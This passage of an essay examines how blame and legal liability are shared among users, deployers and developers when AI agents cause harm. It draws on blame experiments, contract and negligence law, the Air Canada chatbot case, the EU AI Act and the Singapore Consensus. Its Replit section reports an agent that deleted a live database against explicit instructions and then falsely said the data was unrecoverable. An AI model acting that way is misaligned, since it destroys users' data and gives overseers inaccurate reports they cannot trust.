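Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The story in which the AI chose only the method resembles ordinary use of a coding agent, where users make most of the planning decisions and the agent makes most of the execution decisions.

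However, the first story gives the AI less freedom than the second and also makes the user a criminal. Some of the fall in the user's blame must come from the user's innocent intentions in the second, so the experiment can't measure the effect of autonomy alone. A better comparison would have the user suggest a harmless-looking method that turns out to be dangerous.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack banks, people gave the human 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. People seem to hold humans to a higher standard than AI systems.

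Adding a developer to the story reduced the blame on the user but hardly changed the blame on the AI. Blame on the user fell more when the AI chose the method. In that version, the developer had skipped safety tests. The user received less blame than before even though they had left the AI unsupervised, which was an extra reason to criticise them.

When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that directed a separate tool, the user's blame in the story with an innocent request fell from 50 to 28. Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so the way lawyers describe an agent could influence who pays.

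All of these stories concern bank hacking, and the user doesn't approve the specific action in any of them, so we can't infer from the results how much people would blame the veterinary manager. People may well blame a user more for approving a harmful method than for leaving the agent to choose it, even if the prompt was unclear.

### How the law divides the loss

A court deciding who pays will start from the relationship between the parties. The practice, the vaccine supplier, the pet owners and the agent's vendor may have different claims against one another.

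**Contracts.** If the practice's agent orders 400 vials of vaccine instead of 40, the practice usually can't cancel the order just because no person reviewed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what the systems were doing. The Act calls such systems "electronic agents", but treats them as tools of the people who use them. The federal E-SIGN Act also allows contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

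The practice might still escape the contract if the supplier had reason to know that the order was a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also protects individuals who make an error while using another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly. This rule covers a customer who types 400 instead of 40, but it is less clear that it would help one whose own agent made the error.

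Payment rules raise a similar problem. In the US, a debit payment generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave their card details to the person who made it and had not told the bank that this person no longer had permission. The rule was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to a software agent that exceeds its instructions.

Better records could at least settle what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, records this in signed "mandates". Users sign for the exact basket if they are present, or sign the conditions in advance if the agent will buy something later. Signed conditions are weaker evidence that the user wanted a particular product, because the agent has to interpret them.

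**Negligence.** A pet owner who sues the practice for negligence would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. The lack of a backup would probably matter more than the manager's click. The owner could also sue the vendor, but many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the vendor would argue that the practice should have kept a backup. Like many software contracts, the one between the practice and the vendor may limit what the practice can recover from the vendor.

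**Product liability** rules can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that the manufacturer was careless. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers the loss of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. A family whose agent deletes their photographs might therefore have a claim that the veterinary practice would not have.

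The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, but has since withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note.

### An airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a chatbot that gave advice instead of acting. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which was that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but could not get the refund.

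Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held Air Canada responsible for everything on the site.

The tribunal then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had given misleading information that Moffatt reasonably relied on. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

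The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. By the same reasoning, a business whose agent misleads a customer may not escape liability by pointing to a link the customer could have followed. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about the liability of people who use pre-programmed tools.

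The Air Canada decision has limited reach because a small claims tribunal's decisions don't bind higher courts and Air Canada presented a weak defence. The airline claimed that its contract terms protected it but didn't provide them or give any information about how the chatbot worked. The decision also doesn't settle whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. The dispute was between a company and an outsider, which is simpler than a dispute between an agent's user and its vendor.

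### Replit's deleted database

A well-known case of the second kind never reached a court. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, despite instructions not to change anything. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

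Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

Lemkin had much less opportunity to prevent the harm than the veterinary manager, because there was no prompt for him to refuse. He had given the agent a clear instruction, which it did not follow. He bears some responsibility for the risk because he chose to test a new tool on data he cared about. But Replit controlled the agent and the system it ran on, and could have prevented this kind of deletion for every customer by keeping the databases separate.

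The company accepted the blame, unlike in most of Elish's examples. Lemkin had documented the events publicly, and no one could point to an approval. A customer with a smaller audience might have had more difficulty getting the company to accept blame. Masad's apology did not establish a legal duty to pay. If the data had been lost permanently, Lemkin's rights would have depended largely on his contract with Replit.

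### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, whereas liability law determines who compensates whom after something goes wrong. Two of the Act's articles divide the work of human oversight for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation therefore can't meet these duties just by having an untrained employee approve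 the system's actions.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first deadline.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Transparency for certain systems | 2 August 2026 | Already applies, with a short extension for some older systems |
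| Human oversight in high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI literacy duty used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now requires them only to take measures to support their staff's learning. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies transparency as the main new focus for companies since 2 August 2026. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system can be useful, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the system.

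National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in regulation. Even so, some systems may avoid the oversight duties for much longer, because a high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

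Many agents will never fall under Articles 14 and 26, because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose rather than autonomy. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The veterinary practice's agent probably would not be, although it can delete records without anyone understanding what it is about to do.

### What the Singapore Consensus expects of developers and deployers

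More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide practical duties between the developers who build agents and the deployers who put them to use. Three of its ten principles bear most directly on supervision:

| Principle | Developers | Deployers | Shared |
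|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | Build ways to pause, redirect and stop the agent that it cannot tamper with | Decide when to intervene | Whoever controls the system the agent runs on reverses its effects when necessary |
| Legibility | Make the agent's plans and choice of tools understandable | Decide which consequential decisions to flag to users | Agree on how agents explain their actions across different systems |
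| Human oversight | Build ways for the agent to pause and ask, and use evidence of its performance to decide when it needs less approval | Choose the form of oversight to suit the risk and reversibility of each action | Whoever coordinates several agents keeps oversight consistent across them |

Developers generally provide the controls, and deployers decide how to use them. This makes sense because the veterinary practice can't redesign the agent's prompt, and the vendor doesn't know which of the practice's records are irreplaceable. The rule about reversing an agent's effects also fits the Replit case, since Replit ran the system where the data was deleted and was in the best position to restore it. If the agent had run on Lemkin's own computer, he would have had to do more of that work himself.

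The division is less clear in practice. Deployers who keep the vendor's default settings, as many do, leave their part of the work to the vendor. Someone who installs an agent at home is both its user and its deployer, and probably has no training as a deployer. In a company, the employee who clicks "approve" is usually neither the developer nor the deployer, and the table gives that person no duties. This is a strength of the table, because it places the work on those who can change the conditions of supervision.

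The companion report is guidance and creates no legal duties. It also draws on AI companies' descriptions of their own practices, which may make existing controls look better than they are. Singapore's own government framework for agents treats accountability similarly. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, it expects organisations and people to remain accountable for what their agents do, and to allocate responsibilities clearly both internally and with other companies.

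Bengio and colleagues suggest that insurance and liability could encourage companies to adopt safer practices, but they say the methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility are "still nascent". To insure the veterinary practice, for example, an insurer would need to know how often agents delete the wrong records and how much a backup or a clearer prompt reduces the loss. It could then charge less to practices that keep backups, regardless of who is to blame for a particular deletion.
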